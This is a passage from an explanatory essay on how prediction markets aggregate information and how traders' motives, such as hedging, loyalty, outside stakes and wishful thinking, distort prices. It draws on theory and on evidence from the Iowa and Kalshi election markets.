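Vague beliefs are a bigger problem. Galanis and colleagues return to the Brexit example with ambiguity-averse traders, meaning traders who consider several probabilities reasonable and judge each bet by the least favorable one. Suppose one of those probabilities for Brexit is zero and the market opens at 0 cents. The first trader knows that the referendum will go ahead but doesn't buy, because the contract is worth nothing at the least favorable probability. The price stays at zero, as it would if the trader knew of a cancellation. The second trader therefore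 learns nothing from the price and stays out for the same reason. At any other opening price, the first trader would have pushed the price to zero only after learning of a cancellation, so the second could have worked out the truth.

Galanis and colleagues found in a laboratory experiment that markets with separable contracts pooled information significantly less well when subjects had imprecise beliefs and were ambiguity-averse, and that the opening price affected the result. They define a stricter class of contracts that prevents this problem, but prove that no contract belongs to the class for every possible distribution of information. An operator who does not know what traders know therefore cannot be sure of choosing a contract that avoids the problem.

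Even traders with precise beliefs have to follow one another's reasoning. Imagine three traders, each with a signal that is equally likely to be Yes or No. Each trader sees the other two signals but not their own. A contract pays if exactly two signals are Yes. All three are Yes, so each trader sees two Yeses and initially thinks the contract has a 50 percent chance of paying.

The first trader leaves the price at 50 cents. If the second and third signals were both No, the first trader would have pushed the price to zero, so at least one of them must be Yes. The second trader also leaves the price at 50 cents. If the third signal were No, the second trader could have worked out that the second signal was Yes, and would have known what the contract would pay. The third signal must therefore be Yes, and the third trader, who can see the other two signals, now knows that the contract will pay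 nothing.

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave this puzzle and three easier ones to groups of three AI language models in 1,772 markets. All the contracts were separable, so the theorem predicts success in every case. In the two easiest puzzles, the median final price put the probability of the correct outcome at almost 100 percent. This fell to 73 percent in the third puzzle and 50 percent in the one above, where about 19 percent of markets ended with the wrong answer priced as almost certain. More capable models released by April 2026 did better on the three easier puzzles but not on the hardest, where their failures were more often prices near 50 percent than confident mistakes.

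People have similar trouble. Galanis cites several experiments in which most subjects reasoned no more than two steps about what others know. He also cites a study of 664 laboratory markets by Page and Siemroth, who found that prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of what traders knew privately. The theorem is therefore better read as showing what is possible than as predicting what an ordinary market will do.

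### Why would anyone take the other side?

In the Brexit example, both traders made money because the operator lost money. Without an operator who is willing to lose, a trader who knows more can profit only at another trader's expense, and a sensible trader will wonder why anyone is offering the bet.

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) showed how far this suspicion can go. In its example, two people consider betting a dollar at even odds, one on Yes and the other on No. There are five possible situations, and each person can only partly tell which one they are in.

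| Situation | How likely it is | Chance of Yes | What the Yes bettor knows | What the No bettor knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the bettors are in situation 3. The Yes bettor knows only that it is 3 or 4, and puts the chance of Yes at two thirds. The No bettor knows only that it is 2 or 3, and puts the chance of No at two thirds. If neither thinks any further, both accept the bet.

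But in situation 1 the No bettor would know that Yes was 80 percent likely and refuse. A Yes bettor who knew only that the situation was 1 or 2 should therefore refuse too, because the No bettor would accept only in situation 2, where Yes has a 25 percent chance. By the same reasoning, a No bettor who knew only that the situation was 4 or 5 should refuse, because the Yes bettor would never accept in situation 5. That leaves only situation 3, where both might accept. The true chance there is 50 percent, so neither side can expect to profit from the bet that had looked attractive to both, and anyone even slightly risk-averse will decline it.

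The no-trade theorem generalizes this. Suppose traders have already made every trade that benefits both sides, and they agree on how to interpret new evidence. If they then receive private information, and all know that everyone is rational, none of them can find a trade that both sides want. This holds even though they may still disagree about the event, because their earlier trades already reflect those disagreements. The theorem rules out only trades that arise from new private information.

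Milgrom and Stokey also proved that prices could change to reflect all the new information without any trades. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that their assumptions already require every trader to be able to calculate the new price, so the theorem does not explain how the market reaches that price.

### Who pays for the research?

Collecting information usually takes time or money. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents, and 500 dollars of research would show whether the true chance is 50 or 70 percent. A trader who does the research can gain 10 cents a contract either way, and needs to trade 5,000 contracts before the price moves just to cover the cost. The people on the other side of those trades lose 500 dollars on average.

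If the price immediately revealed what the researcher had found, those trades would be impossible and the research would not pay. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) describes the resulting paradox. When prices reflect everything informed traders know, people who do no research do just as well as those who pay for it, so everyone stops paying. The price then reflects nothing, and research becomes profitable again. A market with costly information therefore cannot settle at a price that reveals everything.

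It can settle at a price that reveals part of it. In Grossman and Stiglitz's main model, traders bet on an asset whose value varies continuously, and random changes in its supply partly hide what informed traders are doing. Traders buy information until doing so is no better than going without. When some traders buy it and others do not, the result is

R = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

Here R is the squared correlation between the price and the information that traders can buy, so a fully revealing price would have R = 1. The information costs c, traders' risk aversion is a, and n is the ratio of the variation in the asset's value that the information explains to the variation it leaves unexplained. If n = 1 and ac = 0.05, R is 0.89. Doubling the cost reduces R to 0.78.

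The amount of noise does not appear in the formula, although the market breaks down without any. More random trading makes the price harder to interpret, but it also makes research more profitable and attracts more informed traders, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. If the random changes in supply are twice as large, twice as many traders pay for information, as long as there are enough traders, and the price is as informative as before.

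So a market may need people who are willing to lose money. The operator can take the losses, as in a market scoring rule, or traders can take them for reasons other than profit, such as hedging a risk, enjoying a gamble or supporting a candidate. *Prediction Markets "Fail" To Mooch* describes noise traders as people who "subsidize your market for free, for reasons of their own." *Five open questions about prediction markets* (2006) raised the concern that too few such people would turn up, since they could go to Las Vegas for fun or buy stocks for long-run returns. The heavy trading on Kalshi and Polymarket suggests that this concern was misplaced, at least for popular subjects.

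Loyal supporters can therefore improve a forecast by giving better-informed people a reason to do research and someone to trade with. But in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, informed traders bet amounts that do not depend on their wealth, so they never run out of money. Real skeptics can run out, as in the earlier example of loyal supporters, and then the price stays too high. Whether motives like loyalty help or harm a forecast depends largely on how much money informed traders have compared with everyone else.

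### What the theorem takes for granted

Ostrovsky's theorem also depends on several conditions that real markets often fail to meet:

- Traders care only about the money they make in the market. They do not enjoy backing a side or want to insure themselves against the result.
- Nobody gains from the price itself. A campaign that wants its candidate to look strong might accept losses to raise it.
- The price does not affect the event, or any decision that traders care about.
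- Every trader can afford to move the price as far as he or she thinks it should go.
- Trading is free and traders always have another chance to trade before the market closes, so even a tiny error is worth correcting.
- Traders understand one another's strategies well enough to know what a trade reveals. On a public exchange, they may be unable to tell whether a large buyer has information or is just a loyal supporter.

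## Which non-monetary motives distort a bet, and which leave it honest?

Ostrovsky's theorem assumes that traders care only about the money they make in the market, a stricter assumption than it needs. A motive distorts a bet only if it changes how much one more contract is worth to the trader, so a trader can care enormously about who wins an election and still bet exactly as someone who wants only money would.

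### Wanting a result

Consider a trader with 120 dollars and logarithmic utility who thinks a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning. If contracts cost 60 cents, the demand formula for logarithmic traders, x = w(q − p)/(p(1 − p)), says that this trader wants 50 of them. Now make the trader a devoted supporter, for whom a victory is worth a fixed amount of happiness, V, on top of whatever money is worth. With x contracts, the supporter's expected utility is

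q[u(w + x(1 − p)) + V] + (1 − q)u(w − xp)

The supporter gets V with probability q whether x is 0, 50 or 150. V therefore adds the same amount, qV, to the value of every possible bet and cannot make one bet better than another. The supporter keeps buying until

q(1 − p)u′(w + x(1 − p)) = (1 − q)p·u′(w − xp)

where u′ is the marginal value of money. This first-order condition does not contain V, so the supporter also buys 50 contracts. An opponent of the candidate with the same belief and wealth, for whom V is negative, buys 50 as well.

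The result depends on V being a fixed amount that the bet cannot affect. Contrary to a common intuition, a supporter should bet on the other side as consolation only if a dollar would do them more good after a defeat than after a victory. That may be true of someone who would move abroad after a defeat, but not of someone who would merely be sad, unless spending money would do a lot to relieve the sadness.

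A different model treats the joy of victory as if it were cash. A supporter who would pay 50 dollars for a candidate's victory then counts as 50 dollars richer after one, and if risk-averse will want to bet against the candidate to be about equally well off under either election outcome. The first model can describe the same supporter but does not predict a distorted bet, so knowing how much people care about an event is not enough to tell whether they will bet honestly on it.

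### When a dollar is worth more in one outcome

To see how large the distortion can be, take a trader who holds no contracts, and let m₁ be the marginal value of money if the event happens and m₀ its value if the event does not. The trader is content to hold nothing when the expected benefit of a first contract equals its expected cost:

q(1 − p)m₁ = (1 − q)p·m₀

Rearranging this gives the no-bet price:

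p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × m₁/m₀

The odds implied by the price equal the odds the trader believes in, multiplied by the ratio of the marginal values of money. If all traders are alike, the market price must satisfy this condition, because at any other price they would all want the same side of the bet.

For example, suppose everyone thinks an event is 50 percent likely, but a dollar is worth half as much if it happens. The belief odds are 1 and the price odds are one half, so the price is 33 cents. A contract on whether consumer prices will double within a year is roughly like this, because a dollar buys half as much if they do.

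Economists call the probability implied by such a price a risk-neutral probability. It combines how likely an outcome is with how valuable money would be if it happened. Nau and McCardle (1991) think these probabilities are a sound basis for a theory of choice. They want to rebuild decision theory, game theory and the theory of markets on the single principle that nobody should offer bets that guarantee someone else a profit. But prices can satisfy that principle without matching anyone's beliefs.

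Someone who sees only the bets cannot separate a trader's beliefs from how much the trader values money in each outcome. A trader who believes an event is 50 percent likely and values a dollar half as much if it happens will bet at the same price as one who believes it is 33 percent likely and values money equally in both outcomes. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane concluded that fair betting odds need not be degrees of belief, using an example with two currencies. Imagine an event that would halve the value of the dollar in yen. A person who considers 50 yen a fair price for a contract that pays 100 yen if it happens must then consider 33 cents a fair price for one that pays a dollar. If fair odds were beliefs, this person would believe that the event was both 50 and 33 percent likely. The odds in either currency match the person's belief if a unit of that currency is worth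 the same to them in both outcomes.

A distorted price can still be useful, because it can respond correctly to news. According to Nau, a person's betting odds follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, even if nobody can identify the "true" belief behind them. In the example of the 33-cent contract, suppose new evidence is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. The trader's belief rises from 50 to 80 percent, and the price rises from 33 to 67 cents. The price is still too low, but the odds it implies have quadrupled, as Bayes' rule requires. This works only if the evidence does not also change how much the trader values money in either outcome.

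### Bets on the end of the world

Human extinction is the limiting case. If a winning bet is worthless, m₁ is zero, and so is the price, unless traders are completely certain of the event. The price would be zero whether the chance of extinction was 1 percent or 99 percent. The LessWrong essay *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* suggests that this is a large part of why Polymarket and Kalshi do not list such contracts.

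People have tried to solve this problem by paying the pessimist first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave 100 dollars to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity. If that has not happened by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky owes him 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation. Caplan (2017) points out that Yudkowsky benefits from the 100 dollars even if the world does end.

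It is still hard to infer much about either man's beliefs from the terms of the bet. Doubling money in 13 years is a return of about 5.5 percent a year, and Caplan sees the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates will stay below that level. Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan. If Caplan could otherwise earn 2 percent a year after inflation, his 100 dollars would grow to 129, so he would expect to gain from the bet if he thought he had at least a 65 percent chance of getting his 200 dollars. The other 35 percent includes every reason he might not be paid, such as Yudkowsky going broke or both men forgetting.

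Yudkowsky's side is even harder to interpret, because he wanted to lose. Caplan had won all his public bets and Yudkowsky had recently lost two large ones, so Yudkowsky joked that he was using both records to save the world. He warned readers that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the risk.

Hanson's *Refuge Markets* proposes a contract that would keep its value until shortly before a disaster. The operator would build a shelter, perhaps in a mine, stock it with years of food and power, and sell tickets for places in it on particular dates. Each shelter would have a matching holiday resort with its own tickets. Some tickets would be valid only if a given event had just occurred, such as the United States and Russia breaking off diplomatic relations. The price of a conditional resort ticket would rise with the chance of the event. The price of a conditional shelter ticket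 would rise with both that chance and the chance that a disaster would follow, so comparing the two prices would show how dangerous traders thought the event was.

Hanson admits that ticket sales would not cover the cost. One commenter objected that in a real crisis those in power would confiscate the tickets. Incentives are also a problem. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* accepts that many disasters would be slow or survivable, so some markets might outlast them, but notes that a rational bettor on a disaster makes money only if it happens. A trader who correctly thinks a 1-cent contract is worth 5 cents will still lose the bet 95 percent of the time, and the other 5 percent of the time will have to collect the winnings during a catastrophe.

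The distortion can also spread to ordinary contracts whose outcomes make extinction more or less likely. In the LessWrong essay's example, a contract pays 1 dollar if a die shows 4, 5 or 6, but if the die shows 1 everyone gets their money back. The chance of winning is 50 percent, yet a fair price is 60 cents, because three of the five results that count are winners. Extinction, the essay argues, also cancels bets, since nobody will be around to regret losing one. The break-even price for an event E is therefore its probability given that humanity survives until the contract settles:

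p = P(E) × P(survival given E) / P(survival)

The no-bet formula gives the same answer if a dollar is worth something only to survivors. Suppose the chance of extinction before settlement is 3 percent, but an invasion of Taiwan would reduce it to 0.2 percent by disrupting the supply of computer chips. A contract on the invasion would then be worth about 9.3 cents instead of 9. The essay calls this "a pretty lame result", and for most contracts that settle within a year the effect is too small to notice. It would matter more over longer periods, or to traders who think extinction is likely soon.

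Money can lose its value in less drastic ways. An Australian commenter on the essay thought Australia would probably keep functioning after a nuclear war. A winning bet on such a war might therefore be worth more to an Australian than to most other traders, but not if it paid in US dollars. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Fox describes a bet with Hanson about whether the first artificial intelligence to dominate humans will be based on emulations of human brains. An extreme utopia is as much of a problem for bets like this as an extreme dystopia, since savings may matter little in either.

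### Gaining or losing from the event itself

An outside stake is a more ordinary reason a dollar can be worth more to a trader in one outcome. An importer who would lose a fortune from a new tariff might insure against it by buying contracts that pay if the tariff passes, even if they cost more than the importer expects them to pay out on average.

He and Treich calculated what this does to the price when every trader has logarithmic utility, wealth w and a stake of D dollars, which they receive if the event happens. A trader stops buying when

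q(1 − p)/(w + D + x(1 − p)) = (1 − q)p/(w − xp)

The only change from the case without stakes is the D on the left. Solving for the number of contracts gives

x = [w(q − p) − Dp(1 − q)] / (p(1 − p))

The term with D is the hedge. When D is positive, traders want fewer Yes contracts, because they are already better off if the event happens and would rather have extra money if it does not. The market balances when average demand is zero. If P is the mean belief, that requires w(P − p) = Dp(1 − P), and therefore

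p = wP / (w + D(1 − P))

With w = 100, D = 50 and P = 0.60, the price is 60/(100 + 20), or 50 cents, which is 10 cents below the mean belief. If every trader puts the probability at 60 percent, nobody holds any contracts, and each has 150 dollars if the event happens and 100 if it does not. With logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth two thirds as much if the event happens as if it does not. In the no-bet formula, multiplying the belief odds of 1.5 by two thirds gives price odds of 1, or 50 cents.

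If the traders would instead lose 50 dollars, the price would be 75 cents. So people who would profit from an event push its price down, and people who would lose money from it push the price up. A campaign worker who will get a government job if the candidate wins has a financial reason to bet on the opponent, despite any loyalty to the candidate.

The distortion is this large only when the stake is a large share of the trader's wealth. If D were 1 dollar instead of 50, the price would be 59.8 cents. For small stakes, the error is roughly (D/w) × P(1 − P), which is never more than a quarter of the stake's share of the trader's wealth. An election that would change the taxes of someone with 50,000 dollars by 500 dollars therefore distorts that person's bets by at most a quarter of a cent per contract. The distortion can be much larger for a company that depends on a single court ruling.

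Opposite stakes can cancel out. He and Treich show that the price again equals the mean belief if stakes average zero across traders and are unrelated to their beliefs. Stakes that average zero are not enough on their own. Suppose one trader thinks an event is 80 percent likely and gains 50 dollars if it happens, while another thinks it is 40 percent likely and loses 50 dollars if it happens, and each has 100 dollars. The mean belief is 60 percent, but the price is 67 cents. At that price, the right to receive 50 dollars if the event happens is worth 33 dollars, so the optimist in effect has 133 dollars and the pessimist 67, which gives the optimist more influence on the price. Stakes and beliefs could easily be linked in practice, because people who stand to gain from an event may also be more inclined to expect it.

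### Can anyone recover the belief behind the bet?

Statisticians met this problem long before public prediction markets existed. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, proposed measuring people's probabilities through bets, and argued that risk aversion would not matter if the bets were small. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti’s Methods of Elicitation*, showed that the person's fortune apart from the bet must also be independent of the event. In He and Treich's example, a trader who believes an event is 60 percent likely and stands to gain 50 dollars if it happens would consider 50 cents a fair price for a contract that pays a dollar. The same trader would consider half a cent fair for a contract that pays one cent, because shrinking the bet does not shrink the 50 dollars at stake outside it.

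*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) presents a fuller analysis, which Kadane and Winkler first published in 1988. It defines the "no-stakes condition" as the expert having no other interest in the event, and compares three ways of getting an expert to reveal a probability: lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. A promissory note pays a fixed sum if the event happens, as a prediction market contract does.

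| Expert's situation | Lottery | Scoring rule or promissory note |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar is worth the same | Honest | Honest |
| Risk-averse, no other stake | Honest | Honest only as payments shrink toward zero |
| Risk-averse, with another stake | Can be distorted | Can be distorted |

The paper reports particularly extreme results for a market at equilibrium, where everyone has traded as much as they want. The three logarithmic traders from earlier show how this can happen. Each started with 120 dollars, and the price was 60 cents.

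| Belief | Contracts | Money if it happens | Money if it does not | Fair price for one more small bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 150 Yes | 180 dollars | 30 dollars | 60 cents |
| 50% | 50 No | 100 dollars | 150 dollars | 60 cents |
| 40% | 100 No | 80 dollars | 180 dollars | 60 cents |

The optimist has bet so much that a dollar is now worth six times as much to them if the event does not happen. Dividing their belief odds of 9 by 6 gives 1.5, which is a price of 60 cents. If a researcher now offered each trader a small bet to find out what they believed, all three would give the same answer. To infer their beliefs from the number of contracts they hold, the researcher would also need to know their wealth and their attitude to risk.

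Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested how far people behave this way. In 2009 they asked 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso about 30 possible results of rolling two ten-sided dice, so the true probabilities were known. Subjects earned up to 4,000 CFA francs, or about 9 dollars, for an accurate answer, under a scoring rule based on the Brier score. Some also received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. As the theory predicts, those with a bonus gave lower probabilities for most events with a true chance above 25 percent, and the larger bonus had more effect. But the effect was smaller than predicted. In theory, risk-averse subjects with the 8,000-franc bonus should have understated the chance of every event, and they did not.

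Other subjects could both forecast each event and bet up to 2,000 francs on it. If a winning bet doubled their money, a risk-averse subject who wanted to bet some but not all of the 2,000 francs should have forecast exactly 50 percent, whatever the true probability. The subject would use the bet to act on their opinion and the forecast to insure against losing the bet. In practice, subjects bet heavily on likely events and gave lower forecasts than people who could not bet, but their forecasts still rose with the true probability. The theory therefore seems right about the direction of hedging but overstates how much people hedge, at least for sums like these.

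Better ways of asking do not fully solve the problem. Paying people in lottery tickets for a fixed prize removes the effect of risk aversion, because ten tickets give ten times the chance of winning that one does. But if the prize is worth more in one outcome, so is every ticket. Armantier and Treich note that the method works in theory if people receive all their payments in tickets, including their stake in the event. An experimenter can arrange this, but the operator of an election market cannot. They also cite Edi Karni and Zvi Safra's 1995 proof that methods based on people's willingness to trade cannot reliably recover beliefs when the experimenter does not know the stakes, even if the experimenter knows the person's utility function. Asking people without paying them for accuracy may work better than expected. In the experiment, subjects who received a flat fee gave noisier but less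 biased answers.

Hanson has replied by seeking what traders have learned, which is usually what someone who runs a market wants to know, rather than their private beliefs. For that, it is enough to find the probability a reasonable person would reach by starting from a known, shared estimate and adding the trader's information. He proposes having people play an insurance game before they learn anything relevant. Afterwards, when offered lottery tickets, they should behave as if money were worth the same to them in every outcome and they had all started from the shared estimate. A scoring rule that pays in tickets then reveals that probability.

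Market equilibrium helps explain why insuring first could work. Suppose everybody knows an event is initially 50 percent likely. A risk-averse trader for whom a dollar is worth less if the event happens can trade at 50 cents until one more small bet at that price seems fair. Suppose the trader then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Because the earlier trades removed the distortion, the fair price of another small bet rises to 80 cents, which matches the correct probability.

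Hanson's proposal works only if people start with the same estimate, update it correctly, and play the insurance game as game theory recommends, before they have any private information. A public election market doesn't reliably meet any of these conditions. The proposal would also fail for bets on extinction, because no insurance can make a prize valuable to people who won't be alive to receive it.

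### Enjoying a side

Caring about an event does not affect how a trader bets, because buying contracts does not get traders more of what they care about. Pleasure from the contracts themselves does affect the bet. A trader may enjoy owning a stake in the home team, feel that loyalty includes backing a candidate, or want friends to see them put money behind an opinion.

A simple way to model this pleasure is as a bonus of b cents for each contract on the favored side, regardless of the outcome. A 60-cent contract that brings 5 cents' worth of pleasure effectively costs the fan 55 cents, so the fan will pay up to 5 cents more than an unsentimental trader with the same belief. If every trader gets the same bonus from backing Yes, the price is P + b, or 65 cents when the mean belief is 60 percent and b is 5.

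When there are fans on both sides, most of the distortion can cancel. Suppose all traders think an event has a 60 percent chance of happening, and all have the same wealth and logarithmic utility. If half get 5 cents of pleasure from each Yes contract and the other half get 5 cents from each No contract, the price is 59.8 cents. If three quarters favor Yes, it is 62.3 cents. These traders bet against each other even though they agree about the event, so heavy trading is not evidence of disagreement. Nor is it evidence of loyalty, since many people simply like to gamble. Roughly 90 percent of Kalshi's trading volume is sports betting, according to Asterisk. A gambler who gets the same thrill from either side adds volume without pushing the price in a particular direction.

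The size of the effect depends on whether the pleasure grows with the bet. Someone who just wants to say "I bet on her" is satisfied with a single 60-cent contract, and thousands of such people will barely move the price. But if owning twice as many contracts makes someone feel twice as loyal, they have a reason to keep buying. In the extreme case of expressive trading, the person buys at any price.

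A desire for reputation can either distort a bet or keep it honest. If friends admire a trader as soon as she bets on a bold claim, their admiration works like the bonus above. If they instead admire profits and mock losses in proportion to their size, a risk-neutral trader does best by making the bets that earn the most money on average. Manifold's leaderboards reward traders in roughly this way.

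### Wanting a particular price

A campaign that trades in the market may want its candidate's price to be high so that donors do not lose heart. It benefits when the price rises, whatever the outcome. This motive affects only the bets of traders who can move the price. In Manski's model, each trader is too small to do that, so the motive would change nobody's bets.

Suppose an automated market maker uses the logarithmic scoring rule with b = 100, and a trader believes the event is 60 percent likely. A trader who wants only money moves the price to 60 cents. If each extra cent on the price is worth 10 cents to the trader, they do best by moving it to 62.3 cents, which reduces their expected profit by about 12 cents but brings a benefit worth 23. The first small step past 60 cents barely reduces expected profit, because the trader is buying contracts for only slightly more than they think the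 contracts are worth. Even a slight interest in the price will therefore distort the trade a little. A strong interest in the event itself will not, provided the event's occurrence is worth a fixed amount to the trader. How far the final price moves also depends on how other traders respond.

### Believing what one hopes

Wishful thinking changes a trader's belief but not their motive. A supporter who reads evidence for a 60 percent chance as evidence for 65 percent may still want only money, and will then bet honestly on a mistaken belief. The earlier analysis of mean beliefs then applies, with the supporter's error included in the mean.

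This person is hard to tell from a loyal fan by trading records alone. Suppose two traders have logarithmic utility and 100 dollars each, and the price is 60 cents. One who mistakenly believes the probability is 65 percent buys 21 contracts. One who correctly believes it is 60 percent but gets 5 cents of pleasure from each contract buys 20. The difference matters for improving the market, because better evidence might correct the first trader but would not affect the second, whose belief is already right. Researchers who study partisans therefore need to know traders' beliefs as well as their trades.

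The table shows how each motive affects the price of a Yes contract, compared with the price the same traders would set if they wanted only money and read the evidence without bias.

| Motive | Error in the price | Do opposite traders cancel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the event to happen, with a fixed value for the result | None | There is nothing to cancel |
| A dollar is worth less if the event happens | Too low | Partly, if a dollar is worth more to others in that case |
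| A winning bet is worthless, as with extinction | Falls to zero | No, because it affects everyone in the same way |
| Gains money from the event | Too low | Yes, with equal wealth and logarithmic utility, if stakes average zero and are unrelated to beliefs |
| Loses money from the event | Too high | Yes, under the same conditions |
| Enjoys or gains status from holding Yes | Too high | Mostly, if fans of No are as numerous, keen and rich |
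| Wants the published price to be high | Too high | Possibly, if others want it low and can spend as much |
| Believes the event is likelier because he or she hopes for it | Too high | Mostly, if people who hope for the opposite make equal errors and bet as much |

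## Do supporters bet on what they hope for, and does it move the price?

In *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*, Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992) studied the University of Iowa's first market, on the 1988 presidential election. They recorded every order, surveyed the traders about their politics and telephoned them after each debate, which gave them evidence of what partisan traders believed as well as what they bought. Supporters bet on what they hoped for, but the market's forecast was still almost exactly right.

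### Supporters in Iowa

In this tiny market, 192 members of the university invested a total of 4,967 dollars. Each share paid 2.50 dollars times a candidate's fraction of the popular vote, so a price of 1.25 dollars was a forecast of 50 percent. On the eve of the election, prices implied 53.2 percent for George H. W. Bush and 45.2 percent for Michael Dukakis. Bush won 53.2 percent and Dukakis 45.4.

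The traders judged the campaign differently depending on whom they supported. After the third debate, 80 percent of Dukakis's supporters thought his side had done better, but only 22 percent of Bush's supporters agreed. They also traded on these opinions. After the first debate, traders who thought Bush had won raised his share of their holdings by 4.8 percentage points, and those who thought Dukakis had won cut Bush's share by 4.0 points. Those who saw no winner did not trade for two days.

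Supporters also favored their own candidate in everyday trading. On an average day, 62 percent of the Bush supporters who were trading bought more Bush shares than they sold, and 68 percent of the Dukakis supporters did the same with Dukakis shares. The debate surveys suggest that mistaken beliefs were part of the reason, although telling an interviewer that your candidate won the debate may be a way of cheering for him.

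At least one trader was not trying to make money. This person sold all their Bush and Dukakis shares and bought shares in Jesse Jackson, which were worthless by then. They later said they wanted to "send a message to Jesse."

Forsythe, Rietz and Ross (1999) found that supporters also overrated their own parties in later election markets, including one in Canada in 1993 (*Wishes, expectations and actions*). Even so, the final prices of 106 contracts in 20 markets missed the results by an average of only 2.4 percentage points.

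### The marginal-trader hypothesis

Forsythe and colleagues rejected two explanations for how a market full of biased traders could produce a good price. The first was luck, which they ruled out because six of their next seven election markets also forecast well. The second was that their traders were a representative sample of voters, whose biases would add up to the right answer. But Bush's supporters held only 49.7 percent of the money in the market by election day, less than his share of the vote.

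That is a good argument against treating the market as a poll of its traders, but a weaker one against the idea that their biases canceled out. If traders with half the money overestimate Bush's vote by three points and traders with the other half underestimate it by three, the price can still be right. The money in Iowa was split almost evenly.

Their own explanation, the marginal-trader hypothesis, is that the price depends on a small number of active, unbiased traders. These traders buy when enthusiasts have made a contract too cheap and sell when enthusiasts have made it too expensive, so the average trader can be biased without affecting the price.

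To test this, they picked 22 traders who had regularly posted offers close to the market price in the last three weeks of the campaign. These traders had invested 56 dollars on average, compared with 21 dollars for the rest, and their median annualized return was 9.6 percent, compared with zero for the rest. All 22 were men. The table shows how many more shares each group of supporters bought than it sold on an average day.

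| | Bush supporters | Dukakis supporters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush shares, marginal traders | +0.10 | −0.49 | 0.59 |
| Bush shares, other traders | +1.18 | −1.49 | 2.67 |
| Dukakis shares, marginal traders | −2.21 | +0.26 | 2.47 |
| Dukakis shares, other traders | −0.84 | +2.11 | 2.95 |

The differences are statistically significant for the other traders but not for the marginal ones, and Forsythe and colleagues concluded that the marginal traders showed no sign of bias. The data don't really support that conclusion, because in Dukakis shares the marginal traders' lean was nearly as large as everyone else's, although there were far fewer of them. It wasn't statistically significant because their trading varied so much from day to day.

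They also noticed that on 52 of 64 days without big news, the marginal traders sold Bush shares when the price rose or bought them when it fell, and took this as evidence that these traders could tell real news from noise. But anyone who leaves standing offers on both sides of the market price will do the same without thinking about the news, because a rising price triggers their offers to sell and a falling price triggers their offers to buy. In 1999, Forsythe and colleagues conceded that "we have no direct test of this conjecture."

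Other Iowa evidence shows more clearly how careful traders can profit from careless ones. Iowa's later markets always sold a full set of contracts, one for each candidate, for 1 dollar. If bids for the separate contracts added up to 1.03 dollars, anyone could buy a set, sell the pieces and keep 3 cents without knowing anything about politics. Kenneth Oliven and Thomas Rietz found many such opportunities in the 1992 market, which could not have existed if every trader had been paying attention. In later work, they argued that a small group of active traders sets the prices and the others accept them. Trades like these keep the candidates' prices consistent with each other, but they do not correct prices that are consistent and wrong.

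### Refusing to bet against one's own side

A supporter who thinks their candidate is overpriced could bet on the opponent and have some money as consolation if their candidate lost, but many people refuse to bet against their own side. In experiments published in 2018, Carey Morewedge, Simone Tang and Richard Larrick offered people bets against their favorite sports teams and presidential candidates. In two of these, more than 45 percent of college sports fans turned down a free bet that would have paid $5 in real money if their team lost.

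A trader who wanted only money would always take that bet, however confident they were, because they could not lose money on it. Optimism alone did not explain the fans' refusals, and they readily accepted hedges unrelated to their loyalties. Morewedge, Tang and Larrick concluded that betting against your own team feels like evidence that you are not a true fan. More people accepted the bet when the reward was larger.

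This reluctance can distort a price even if supporters have accurate beliefs. Suppose a candidate's supporters and opponents all agree that a 60-cent contract is worth 50 cents. The opponents will bet against it, but the supporters will stay out, so there is less money to bring the price down.

### A test with Kalshi's records

In the fall of 2024, Donald Trump's chances were 5 to 10 points higher on prediction markets than in the leading poll-based models. Critics blamed the traders, who were mostly young men. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, the statistician Harry Crane and the economist Koleman Strumpf test this charge with anonymized records from Kalshi. The records cover $338 million of purchases from October 4, when Kalshi first listed election contracts, to election day.

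The critics were right about who was trading. Of the traders, 86 percent were men, and half were under 30. But the money came mainly from Democratic areas. Weighted by trading volume, the traders' home zip codes voted only 28 percent Republican. If traders had bet the way their neighbors voted, the market would have favored Kamala Harris.

Crane and Strumpf start with a formula for the error in a price:

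B = Σ λᵢ(qᵢ − q*) / Σ λᵢ

Here qᵢ is what trader i believes, q* is the true probability, and λᵢ is trader i's weight, proportional to the money they commit. The formula is true by definition whenever the price equals the wealth-weighted mean belief, as it does with logarithmic traders who have no outside stake. It is useful because it shows what to measure. Unrepresentative traders distort the price only if their politics affects their beliefs and they have a substantial share of the money. For example, if supporters with 7 percent of the money overrate their candidate by 30 points and everyone else is right, the price is off by 2.1 points.

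They then divided traders into five groups by the number of trades each had made.

| Trades made | Share of users | Share of trading volume | Money on Trump's side | Return per dollar traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 27% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 56% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 59% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 68% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 64% | +1.5% |

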